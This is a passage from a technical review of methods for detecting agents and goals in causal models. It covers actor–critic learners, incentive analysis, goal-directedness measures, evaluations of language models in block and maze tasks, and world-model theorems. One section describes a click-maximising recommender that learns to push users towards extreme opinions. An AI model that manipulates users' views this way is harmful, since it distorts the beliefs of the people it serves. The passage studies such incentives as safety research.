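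They present this as an exact abstraction, but it fails their own test. If we run the network on 3 and 1 but replace the two differences with those from a run on 1 and 3, which are 0 and 2, the output is (0 + 2 + 4)/2, which is still 3. In the algorithm, the same replacement changes the answer from yes to no, so the output becomes 1. With only these two inputs, the network and the algorithm agree on both ordinary runs but on only two of the four possible interchanges. The network never uses the yes-or-no answer, only the size of the difference. Like total cholesterol, the yes-or-no variable groups together states that have different effects.

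In trained networks, a concept often has no neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that stores two bits as a point in a plane whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees. If the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, the two stored numbers are about 0.94 and −0.34, and each number depends on both bits. A researcher can rotate the axes back, swap values in the new coordinates, and then return the axes to their original position. Garrabrant describes the same situation when he suggests that individual neurons might be like "grue", mixtures of more basic variables. In both theories, the remedy is to redescribe the same states with better variables. In a trained network, however, researchers have to find the angle before they can rotate the axes back.

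A match is rarely perfect in practice, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which measures how far apart the two procedures' results are over a chosen range of interventions. The score depends on which interventions are chosen. For example, testing the network for the larger number only on ordinary runs would give the faulty algorithm a perfect score.

### One model or several?

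Separate models suit Geiger and colleagues' purpose better than a single model, though they don't argue against single models as such. The weights of a trained network are already a complete causal model of it, but a human reader can't understand the network by reading them. Researchers need a second model that leaves out almost everything, and a way to check whether it leaves out too much.

Separate models can also represent cycles. Geiger and colleagues note that summarising a system generally creates cycles, even if the detailed model has none. Suppose the two firms that respond to each other's output take turns each month, each choosing the best output given the other's latest one. The monthly model has no cycle, because each output depends only on earlier ones. A summary that keeps only the outputs they settle on has an arrow from each firm's output to the other's. The two models still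 give the same results for experiments. If the first firm's best output is (12 − y)/2 and an experimenter holds the second firm's output y at 6 every month, the first firm settles at 3 in both models. The factored set whose factors were the firms' costs contained no outcome for this experiment.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that researchers need separate models and a map between levels because a graph can't include both a variable and its summary without getting some independences wrong. A factored space can include both, and orthogonality applies between levels as well as within one.

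They add two more speculative reasons. The first is that some systems may not have distinct levels. A language model that reasons about its own reasoning uses a summary of its thoughts to produce further thoughts, so the summary affects the details it summarises. The second concerns agents, which do something similar if their models of the consequences cause their actions. Garrabrant's account of agency requires this model to come before the detailed consequences in structural time, but two separate causal models, each with its own arrows, don't order a variable from one relative to a variable from the other.

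A single factored set can order a summary and the details it summarises in time, which an embedded agent's predictions require, but it gives a clear account of only some interventions. Causal abstraction is defined by interventions at both levels, but it doesn't place the summary and the details in a common time order.

### What an experimenter can hold fixed

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by advising against sets of variables in which one variable's value can rule out values of another. Their test for an arrow needs this restriction because it involves changing one variable while holding all the others fixed. The pair of bits has four possible values and the sum has three, but only four of the 12 combinations can occur. For example, it is impossible to hold both bits at 0 and change the sum from 0 to 2.

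The sum also lacks a mechanism that an experimenter could change, which the method requires of every object-level variable. An experimenter could rewire a meter to display the difference of two bits instead of their sum, but this wouldn't change how the sum depends on the bits.

A modeller using this method therefore has to choose a level of detail before the experiment starts, and the choice can change which agents the method finds. The cholesterol example suggests checking that every way of setting a summary variable to a given value has the same effect on the other variables in the model. But those variables include the decision rules that the experiment is meant to discover. To learn whether a doctor's prescriptions respond to total cholesterol or only to LDL, the experimenter has to vary LDL and HDL separately, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

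## An actor–critic learner and a recommender: how the choice of variables changes the agents found

The level of detail in a model can change how many agents the method finds, even when the system's workings are fully known. Kenton and colleagues show this with an actor–critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning. Its critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and its actor uses those predictions to choose an action.

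Suppose the mouse on ice is a simulated actor–critic learner. The actor picks the move A, which affects the position S, which affects the reward R (1 for cheese, 0 for none). The critic outputs Q, a pair of reward forecasts, one for each move. The actor's score is the critic's forecast for the chosen move, Y = Q(A). The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the forecast matches the reward.

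A forecast has the smallest average squared error when it equals the average reward. With the original p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the chance of cheese is 0.3 for moving left and 0.7 for moving right, so the critic's best output is (0.3, 0.7) and the actor moves right.

### Two agents

If an experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the critic's best forecasts become (0.7, 0.3), so the cheese rule has an arrow to the critic's rule. To test for an arrow to the actor's rule, the experimenter has to hold the critic's forecasts at (0.3, 0.7) while lowering q. The actor then keeps moving right, because its score depends on the forecast and not on the cheese. The cheese rule therefore has no arrow to the actor's rule, and the slip rule has none either. The actor responds to the ice and the cheese only through the critic.

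Testing the other pairs in the same way gives these arrows:

| Decision rule | Responds to | Terminal edge from |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's | critic's rule, rule for Y | rule for Y |
| Critic's | actor's rule, slip rule, cheese rule, rules for Y and W | rule for W |

No chain of terminal edges connects the actor to the critic, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, one with utility Y and the other with utility W. It labels the cheese a chance node. Neither agent has cheese as its goal, although the system as a whole seeks cheese.

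### Christiano's objection

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used actor–critic learners to question the reliability of incentive analysis, which uses an influence diagram to work out what an agent has reason to control. Its rule for a single agent is that a variable can be worth controlling as a means only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility.

A modeller could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent, with Q as the decision, W as the utility and the actor's move as a chance node. The only path from decision to utility is then Q → Y → W. The position and the cheese are not on this path, so the modeller would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, even though the learner steers towards the cheese.

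Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is mistaken, because their experiments identify the actor's move as a decision too. The single-agent rule doesn't apply when there are two agents. But as Jørgensen and colleagues note, applying the rule to the actor and the critic separately still finds no incentive to influence the position. The actor's path goes directly from its move to the forecast, without passing through the position. Kenton and colleagues say that a concept of incentives for several agents should capture what the actor and critic do jointly, but they don't develop one.

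### One agent

If the modeller includes only the move, the position and the cheese, the critic isn't in the model, so the experimenter can no longer hold its forecasts fixed. When q drops to 0.1, the critic revises its forecasts and the actor switches to moving left. The cheese rule therefore has a terminal arrow to the actor's rule. This produces the mouse's original diagram, with one agent whose goal is cheese. The position lies on the path from move to cheese, so incentive analysis now gives the expected answer.

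Kenton and colleagues say this coarser diagram is accurate but don't argue for the claim. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it by extending causal abstraction to mechanisms. They require that changing the slip rule or the cheese rule has the same effect on the move, position and cheese in both models. This condition holds because the critic's forecasts equal the expected rewards, so picking the move with the higher forecast is the same as picking the move with the higher expected reward.

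The proof assumes that the critic forecasts every move correctly, but a wrong forecast for a move the actor never makes doesn't affect the score W. Suppose the critic forecasts 0 for any untried move. If the actor always moves left, the forecasts are (0.3, 0), and the actor has no reason to change. If it always moves right, they are (0, 0.7), and it again has no reason to change. The detailed model now has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the coarse model is no longer a valid abstraction. An actor that occasionally tries both moves solves the problem, because the critic then has to get both forecasts right.

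A reader of Kenton and colleagues' forum post preferred a single agent from the start. The reader used a textbook version of the algorithm and treated the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism by which the actor chooses.

### What happens when a variable is missing

Kenton and colleagues concede that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. If the model leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, it labels those effects as decisions. The ordinary mouse on ice shows both:

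| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| move, position, cheese | move | cheese |
| move, position | move | position |
| position, cheese | position | cheese |

The second model has no variable for the cheese, which is still usually on the right. When p drops from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse starts moving left so that it usually slips to the right. The mouse's position has no effects in this model, so the arrow from the slip rule is terminal and the mouse seems to want to be on the right. That goal correctly predicts how the mouse responds to the ice as long as nobody moves the cheese.

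In the third model, the position's mechanism is the chance of ending up on the right. With p at 0.75, that chance is 75% when q is 0.9 and 25% when q is 0.1. The mechanism responds to the cheese rule, but stops responding if the position no longer affects the chance of cheese, so the position counts as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision made for the sake of correct readings. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings makes the thermometer the goal. They see no contradiction in the decision moving from the blueprint to the thermometer, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each model. It is the way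 the thermometer depends on the blueprint when the blueprint is included, and the kind of thermometer that gets made when it is left out.

### A recommender that learns from its own influence

Leaving mechanisms out of a diagram can also hide what a system responds to. A website that earns clicks may learn to push its users towards more extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. As a remedy, *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks.

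In the influence diagram for this proposal, the system observes the user model and chooses posts. The posts affect the user's later opinion, but the predicted clicks depend only on the posts and the user model. The later opinion is not on any path from the decision to the utility, so according to incentive analysis, the system has no incentive to influence it.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose all users start out neutral, and 60% of those who see political posts become partisan. Partisans click on political posts 80% of the time and neutral users 30% of the time, so political posts get clicks 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. Apolitical posts change nobody's opinion and get clicks 50% of the time. A predictor trained on records of these clicks will predict a 60% click rate for political posts, so the system will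 show them.

If political posts persuaded nobody, they would get clicks only 30% of the time. The trained predictor would forecast 30%, and the system would show apolitical posts instead. The way posts change opinions therefore affects the prediction rule, which affects the system's policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a chain of two arrows, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user, since the system adapts to how people respond to its posts.

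The designers could instead estimate how often users click while their opinions are unchanged. The forecast for political posts would then be 30% however persuasive they were, and the extra arrow would disappear. Kenton and colleagues think *Agent Incentives* probably meant something like this. The same influence diagram fits both versions, although only one is safe in the intended sense.

Running Algorithm 2 wouldn't reveal the difference. The prediction rule responds to how posts change opinions whether or not the predictions affect anything else, so the arrow representing this response isn't terminal. The algorithm drops that arrow along with the mechanisms and returns the original diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanisms other than decision rules have incoming arrows.

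The reader who merged the actor and critic also thought that the user model here is a mechanism, and that the diagram wrongly places it among the object-level variables.

### When mechanisms depend on one another

These arrows conflict with the assumption of independent causal mechanisms, which is common in causal machine learning. Under this assumption, there are no arrows between mechanisms, and knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about the others. Kenton and colleagues show that the assumption fails for decision rules and for any mechanism that a decision rule responds to. For example, learning that the mouse has settled on moving left reveals something about the ice and the cheese. They expect the assumption to be unsafe for sociological data and for data from reinforcement learners during training. Algorithm 1 might help by finding the mechanisms for which the assumption fails, so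 that researchers could still make it for the rest.

Jørgensen and colleagues use independent mechanisms to rule out agents. According to their theorem, if the detailed mechanisms behind a variable respond to nothing, the variable can't be a non-trivial agent in a coarser model, as long as that model doesn't merge different values of the variable's direct causes. But the theorem as stated has a gap, because the coarser model may leave out a direct cause.

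The toy mouse that reads the slip and cheese rules from a display is a counterexample. Its lookup table never changes, but in a coarser model without the display, its move responds to the cheese rule as an agent's would. The proof depends on the unstated assumption that the coarser model keeps every direct cause. Without that assumption, a modeller can make a system that isn't an agent appear to be one by omitting a variable.

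### A person and a robot with one goal

Kenton's algorithm wrongly merges a person with a robot in the assistance game. Each of them acts twice, and the mechanism of their shared utility has terminal edges to all four decision rules.

A smaller version shows what we miss by merging the two agents into one. A person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and taps the table once or twice. A robot hears the taps and brings a drink. Both get utility 1 if it is the drink the person wanted and 0 otherwise. A single agent would remember which drink it wanted, but the robot has to interpret the taps, so the best rule for each depends on the rule the other uses.

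The two decision rules therefore form a cycle, which Kenton and colleagues suggest checking for as a sign of separate agents. A single agent that remembers enough can work out its last decision first and work backwards, so its decision rules need not form a cycle.

Jørgensen and colleagues instead allow agents to be merged when a one-agent model is a valid abstraction. In their example, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each player gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing otherwise. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent choosing both numbers would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore isn't valid, even though the players want the same thing. It becomes valid if each player expects the other to adapt to its choice.

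The person and the robot can get stuck too. If the person taps at random and the robot always brings tea, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the drink is right only half the time. So the two methods disagree about both pairs. Algorithm 2 merges the person with the robot and separates the actor from the critic. Abstraction can merge the actor with the critic, even though their goals differ, but it can't merge the person with the robot.

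### Is agency relative to a frame?

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a "frame". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of agency depends on a frame in a broader sense. On the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a prior choice:

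- The boundary of a learning program could include a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

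For the second condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's work to claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer example doesn't establish this, because all three models contain an agent and only the labels differ. The toy mouse is better evidence, since whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes the display.

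Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept. The model in which the mouse wants to be on the right makes worse predictions than the model with the cheese, which is a reason to prefer the cheese model. The two actor–critic models differ in detail, but with a good critic they agree on every experiment that both can describe. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle for choosing a frame, but they leave that principle, a formal definition of frames and a proof of their main claim to future work.

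### Searching for the right scale

Researchers can already test a given grouping by its predictive power. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the resulting pollution. They compared this model with a baseline that always predicted the pollution under the original preferences.

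When each country adopted its median vote, the model's average error, summed over the countries, was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for the baseline. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. Median voting therefore makes a country behave much more like a single agent than random dictatorship does. But the researchers chose countries as the candidate agents in advance.

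Other methods search for the grouping itself, usually by looking for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the blanket is known, neither side gives further information about the other. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* applies this idea to unlabelled recordings of a simulated world. The program groups variables that carry information about one another and tests whether each group has an approximate blanket. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

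In Zarncke's simulations, agents that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one. Solar panels that all responded to sunlight in the same way also counted as a single agent. A panel would respond to the sun in the same way whatever effect its output had, so by the adaptation criterion it isn't an agent. The program finds boundaries but doesn't test for adaptation. Zarncke notes that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could reveal the causal structure, but leaves them out of the project. The program can also misplace a boundary if the recording omits a common cause, and it doesn't yet work on real-world data.

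*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents a related algorithm that labels small elements as part of an object, its boundary or its environment. The algorithm detects objects in general, whether or not they have goals. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (2025) finds a blanket around a whole simulated flock. The flock reacts to a predator faster than individual birds do, and carries information about the predator's location that not every bird has. The flock is therefore a good candidate for an agent, but a boundary and a fast reaction don't show that the flock would change its policy if its movements had different effects.

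*Engineering Emergence* (2025) searches for scales, not boundaries. It keeps a coarse-graining only if it adds something to the causal account of the system that no finer scale supplies. Most add nothing. Lumping together random parts of a computer, for example, gives obscure variables with confusing relationships. Discarding such coarse-grainings could narrow the search for agents, but a scale that is good for describing causes need not contain one. As of November 2026, *When Does Interaction Help?* (2026) still lists coarse-grained "effective agents" as a future direction. It calls it an unsolved problem to show that a useful coarse model predicts the effects of interaction accurately enough.

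### Several sets of variables in one factored set

In the framework of Garrabrant and colleagues, a single factored set can contain both descriptions of the actor–critic mouse. Two of its factors are the slip rule and the cheese rule, each of which is high or low. A third factor has three values: the critic works normally, an experimenter fixes its forecasts to favour left, or the experimenter fixes them to favour right. The set therefore has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 outcomes.

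Given that the critic works normally, the history of the actor's rule contains the slip rule and the cheese rule, as in the one-agent model. Given that the forecasts favour right, the actor always moves right, so its rule has an empty history and is orthogonal to the slip and cheese rules, as in the two-agent model. Jørgensen and colleagues hope to translate their theory into factored spaces, which they expect to handle dependent mechanisms and abstraction more naturally.

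But the factored set doesn't indicate which description to use. It has a third factor only because someone already knew that the mouse had a critic. Twelve outcomes have 4,213,597 partitions, each a variable, and structural time orders some of them without marking any as a decision or a goal. Garrabrant's criterion for a good summary doesn't determine the choice either, because applying it requires knowing what the agent cares about, and therefore having already identified an agent.

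## Gridworld policies and language models: tests on trained systems

Kenton and colleagues demonstrate their algorithms by analysis rather than by experiments on trained networks. In each example, from the mouse to the actor–critic learner, they know how the system works, derive the arrows that the experiments would find, and check the resulting diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* calls the algorithm theoretical for this reason, and proposes a measure that a computer can calculate. Other researchers have since measured goal-directedness in language models, and separate work has proved what a system must have learned if it adapts well.

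### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The main example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is a mouse in a simpler setting, with no ice, that knows which side the cheese is on before it moves. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test whether it wants cheese, we need to know what a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes would do. The measure uses a family of hypothetical mice, each as random as possible for the average amount of cheese it gets. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. It makes fewer mistakes as β grows, and avoids the cheese if β is negative.

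Let the utility be 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. An imaginary mouse with β = ln 2 gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2, so it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and matches the real mouse best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best match gives to the real mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

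The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In tasks with several decisions, the scores for the decisions add up, so longer tasks allow higher totals.

Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels this out. The score is always 0 for a utility that the system's actions can't affect. If the goal is unknown, the score is the highest one found across a set of candidate utility functions.

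### Policies beside a cliff

The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

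None of the measured policies was a trained network. They were either optimal or "ε-greedy", which here means choosing a random action some fixed share of the time. A small neural network served only to represent the candidate goals. Some of the results:

| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best candidate goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
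| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Adding goal squares makes the task easier, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of pursuing that goal. The scores for the actual reward mostly fall as the goal region grows, although they rise slightly at four squares. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicts the policy better than the full region does. With one goal square, the search found a candidate that scored lower than the actual reward. The search can get stuck at a poor candidate, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

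A policy with only 10% random actions scores 2.4, while an optimal one scores 37.8, probably because random actions don't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a mouse makes two kinds of choice equally often and gets 10% of each kind wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, its score is 0.37 per choice. If mistakes of one kind are ten times as bad, the score drops to 0.23, because an imaginary mouse that got 10% of the serious choices wrong would get nearly half of the minor ones wrong. In CliffWorld, stepping off the cliff is much worse than taking a detour.

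*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists further limits. The measure requires running various policies in the environment, and the computation may be intractable for large problems. The score also depends on which variables the goal is defined over. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

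### Predicting a mouse that never adapts

The measure and the adaptation criterion give different results for the mouse on ice. Only a mouse that adapts to changed conditions is an agent under the adaptation criterion, but a mouse that always moves right can score just as high on the measure. When p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, moving right is the only optimal policy, so both mice score 0.69. If q falls to 0.1, the inflexible mouse has the worst possible policy but still scores 0.69, because the measure also counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed.

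The scores distinguish the optimal mouse from the inflexible one if a single β has to fit all four kinds of enclosure, with p and q each high or low. Suppose the four kinds are equally common and the imaginary mice know which one they are in. The optimal mouse still scores 0.69, a mouse that picks the better side 70% of the time scores 0.08, and the inflexible mouse scores 0. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that applying the measure to the results of interventions could help distinguish such cases, but leaves this to future work.

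The measure also does not always distinguish ends from means. If some variables d-separate a decision from a goal, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the goal. The mouse's position d-separates its move from the cheese, so the mouse must score at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Terminal edges, by contrast, identify the cheese as something the mouse values for its own sake. The theorem is still useful in practice, because researchers can find evidence for a distant goal in the steps towards it, without following the system far into the future.

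*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively by observing behaviour or by looking for goals in a model's internal states. It recommends simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges. The conclusion about observing behaviour is hard to dismiss, because the scores above depend so much on the candidate goals. But some candidate goals predict better than others under new conditions, which gives researchers a reason to prefer them.

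### Language models stacking blocks

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

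The score is 1 for a model that performs as well as its abilities allow, even if they are poor, and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17 cm. If a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but only averages 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

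To estimate the result at full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of a task separately and simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well in the whole task. There were four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model can measure as often as it likes.
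- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** also build the two towers, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and 20% of status updates contain an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

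The most visible failing was that the models measured too little. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, although no block was that tall. Its output included a remark that it should probably measure again, but it built the tower without doing so, and the result was poor.

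Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length was not the main cause, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models may also have been pursuing other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current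 models.

This measure doesn't show whether a system adapts to change. A program that always measures each block ten times and stacks the two with the highest averages would score 1 on information gathering, but if someone reversed the measuring device so that taller blocks gave lower readings, it would build the shortest tower. An agent that learned of the reversal would choose the blocks with the lowest readings. A model that measures carelessly could score well below 1 and still adapt to every change.

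### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to the terminal-edge tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in grid mazes. The model received the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six densities of walls. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the model ten times in each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

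The model chose the best move less often in larger mazes and ones with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to the accidental layout of particular mazes.

The researchers then added a key. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch the key first. It reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In a third maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

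In Kenton and colleagues' terms, removing the door cuts the effects of having the key. If the key mattered only as a means to the goal, the model should have stopped responding to it. The response fell from 100% to 17% but didn't disappear, which meets the first condition for a terminal edge. The second condition is that the response disappears when the model's moves no longer affect whether it gets the key, which Arghal and colleagues didn't test. The key could therefore be a minor goal or just a distraction, perhaps because keys in mazes usually matter.

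Probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal values, recovered a rough map of the maze from the model, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's internal values contained more of the map and the longer plans before it reasoned in words, and mostly concerned the next move afterwards. Its actions were broadly consistent with the recovered map.

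Probes of this kind could help with the adaptation criterion. Kenton and colleagues' method assumes that an agent learns about every change to a mechanism. If a system doesn't respond to a change, a probe might reveal whether the system missed the change or detected it but had no reason to respond.

### What a system must know to adapt

A system that adapts to enough changes must contain information about how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their result is the basis for the earlier remark that a toy mouse with a complete table of best moves would have to contain an implicit causal model.

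Their theorem concerns a single decision that affects the utility directly, not through anything else in the environment. This excludes the mouse on ice, whose move affects the utility through its position. Suppose the mouse presses a left or right button and gets a treat if the cheese is on that side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter announces that the cheese will be moved to the left with probability m. The chance that it is on the right is then 0.9 × (1 − m), so an optimal mouse switches from the right button to the left when m passes 4/9. If the experimenter sees the mouse switch there, they can calculate the original probability as 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

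The same experiment can reveal causes. Suppose there is a lamp in the room, and the mouse switches at m = 3/8 when the experimenter forces the lamp on and at m = 1/2 when the experimenter forces it off. The chance that the cheese is on the right is then 0.8 with the lamp on and 1 with it off, so the experimenter can tell from the mouse's choices alone that the lamp influences where the cheese goes. If the lamp merely indicated the cheese's location, forcing it on or off would not change the switching point.

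Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, the optimal choices under every intervention of this kind determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities of the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. Each intervention either changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, or mixes such changes at random. The exceptions are finely balanced problems, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

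Agents that aren't optimal reveal an approximate model. If the button-pressing mouse can lose up to 0.02 in expected utility, it might switch anywhere between m = 0.433 and 0.456, so the experimenter can only infer that the original probability is between about 0.88 and 0.92. For small losses, the error grows in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may disappear from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt tested the extraction in simulations, with no trained network, on 1,000 randomly generated environments that each had one yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables.

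A second theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and follows a fixed policy for each goal. If it does nearly as well as possible on all goals up to a certain number of steps, its policy approximately determines the environment's transition probabilities. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n subgoals, even for agents that usually fail.

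The extraction works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a mouse on ice will move right four times from the middle square, and must commit with its first action to aiming for either exactly two landings on the right or exactly three. If p, the chance that each move lands on the right, is 0.75, the chances of success are 21% and 42%, so the mouse chooses three. If the options are three and four, the chances are 42% and 32%, and it again chooses three. The first choice is correct only if p is above 3/5 and the second only if p is below 4/5, so an observer can estimate p as 0.7, the midpoint. Longer series of moves narrow the range.

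### The limits of the theorems

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the second theorem's requirement on agents is too strict. They prove that, for any fixed limit below 100%, a broad class of non-optimal agents will have a failure rate above that limit on some sufficiently long goal. Small failures can accumulate, so an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each subgoal achieves only about 37% of the best possible rate on a chain of 100.

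They therefore certify an agent one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, the estimate of a transition probability P is off by at most

[1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ).

For the icy floor with four moves, this is 0.10 if the mouse always does its best and 0.15 if δ is 0.1. With δ at 0.1, it is still 0.03 after 99 moves and would fall only to 0.023 with unlimited moves. The certification step also requires the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's model is accurate only where the tester already knows the answer. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the real environment.

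*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random, or can achieve a smaller range of goals. The world model that can be extracted from a randomised agent is less accurate, which matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random.

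Neither of the original theorems shows where the model is inside the network. *Math for AI safety* emphasises that the 2024 theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the causal model, or whether it represents one at all. It adds that the extraction relies on unlimited exact queries to the policy, and lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem. A world model is also not enough to make a system an agent, since a weather simulation contains a good model of the atmosphere but doesn't act to change the weather.

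### Adapting without retraining

Under the adaptation criterion, a frozen policy usually isn't an agent, although the policy and its training process together may be one. Language models complicate this because they can change their behaviour in response to text in their context, without any change to their weights. Richens and Everitt study this kind of adaptation in an agent that receives a description of a change in its environment as an extra input and has to choose well without retraining.

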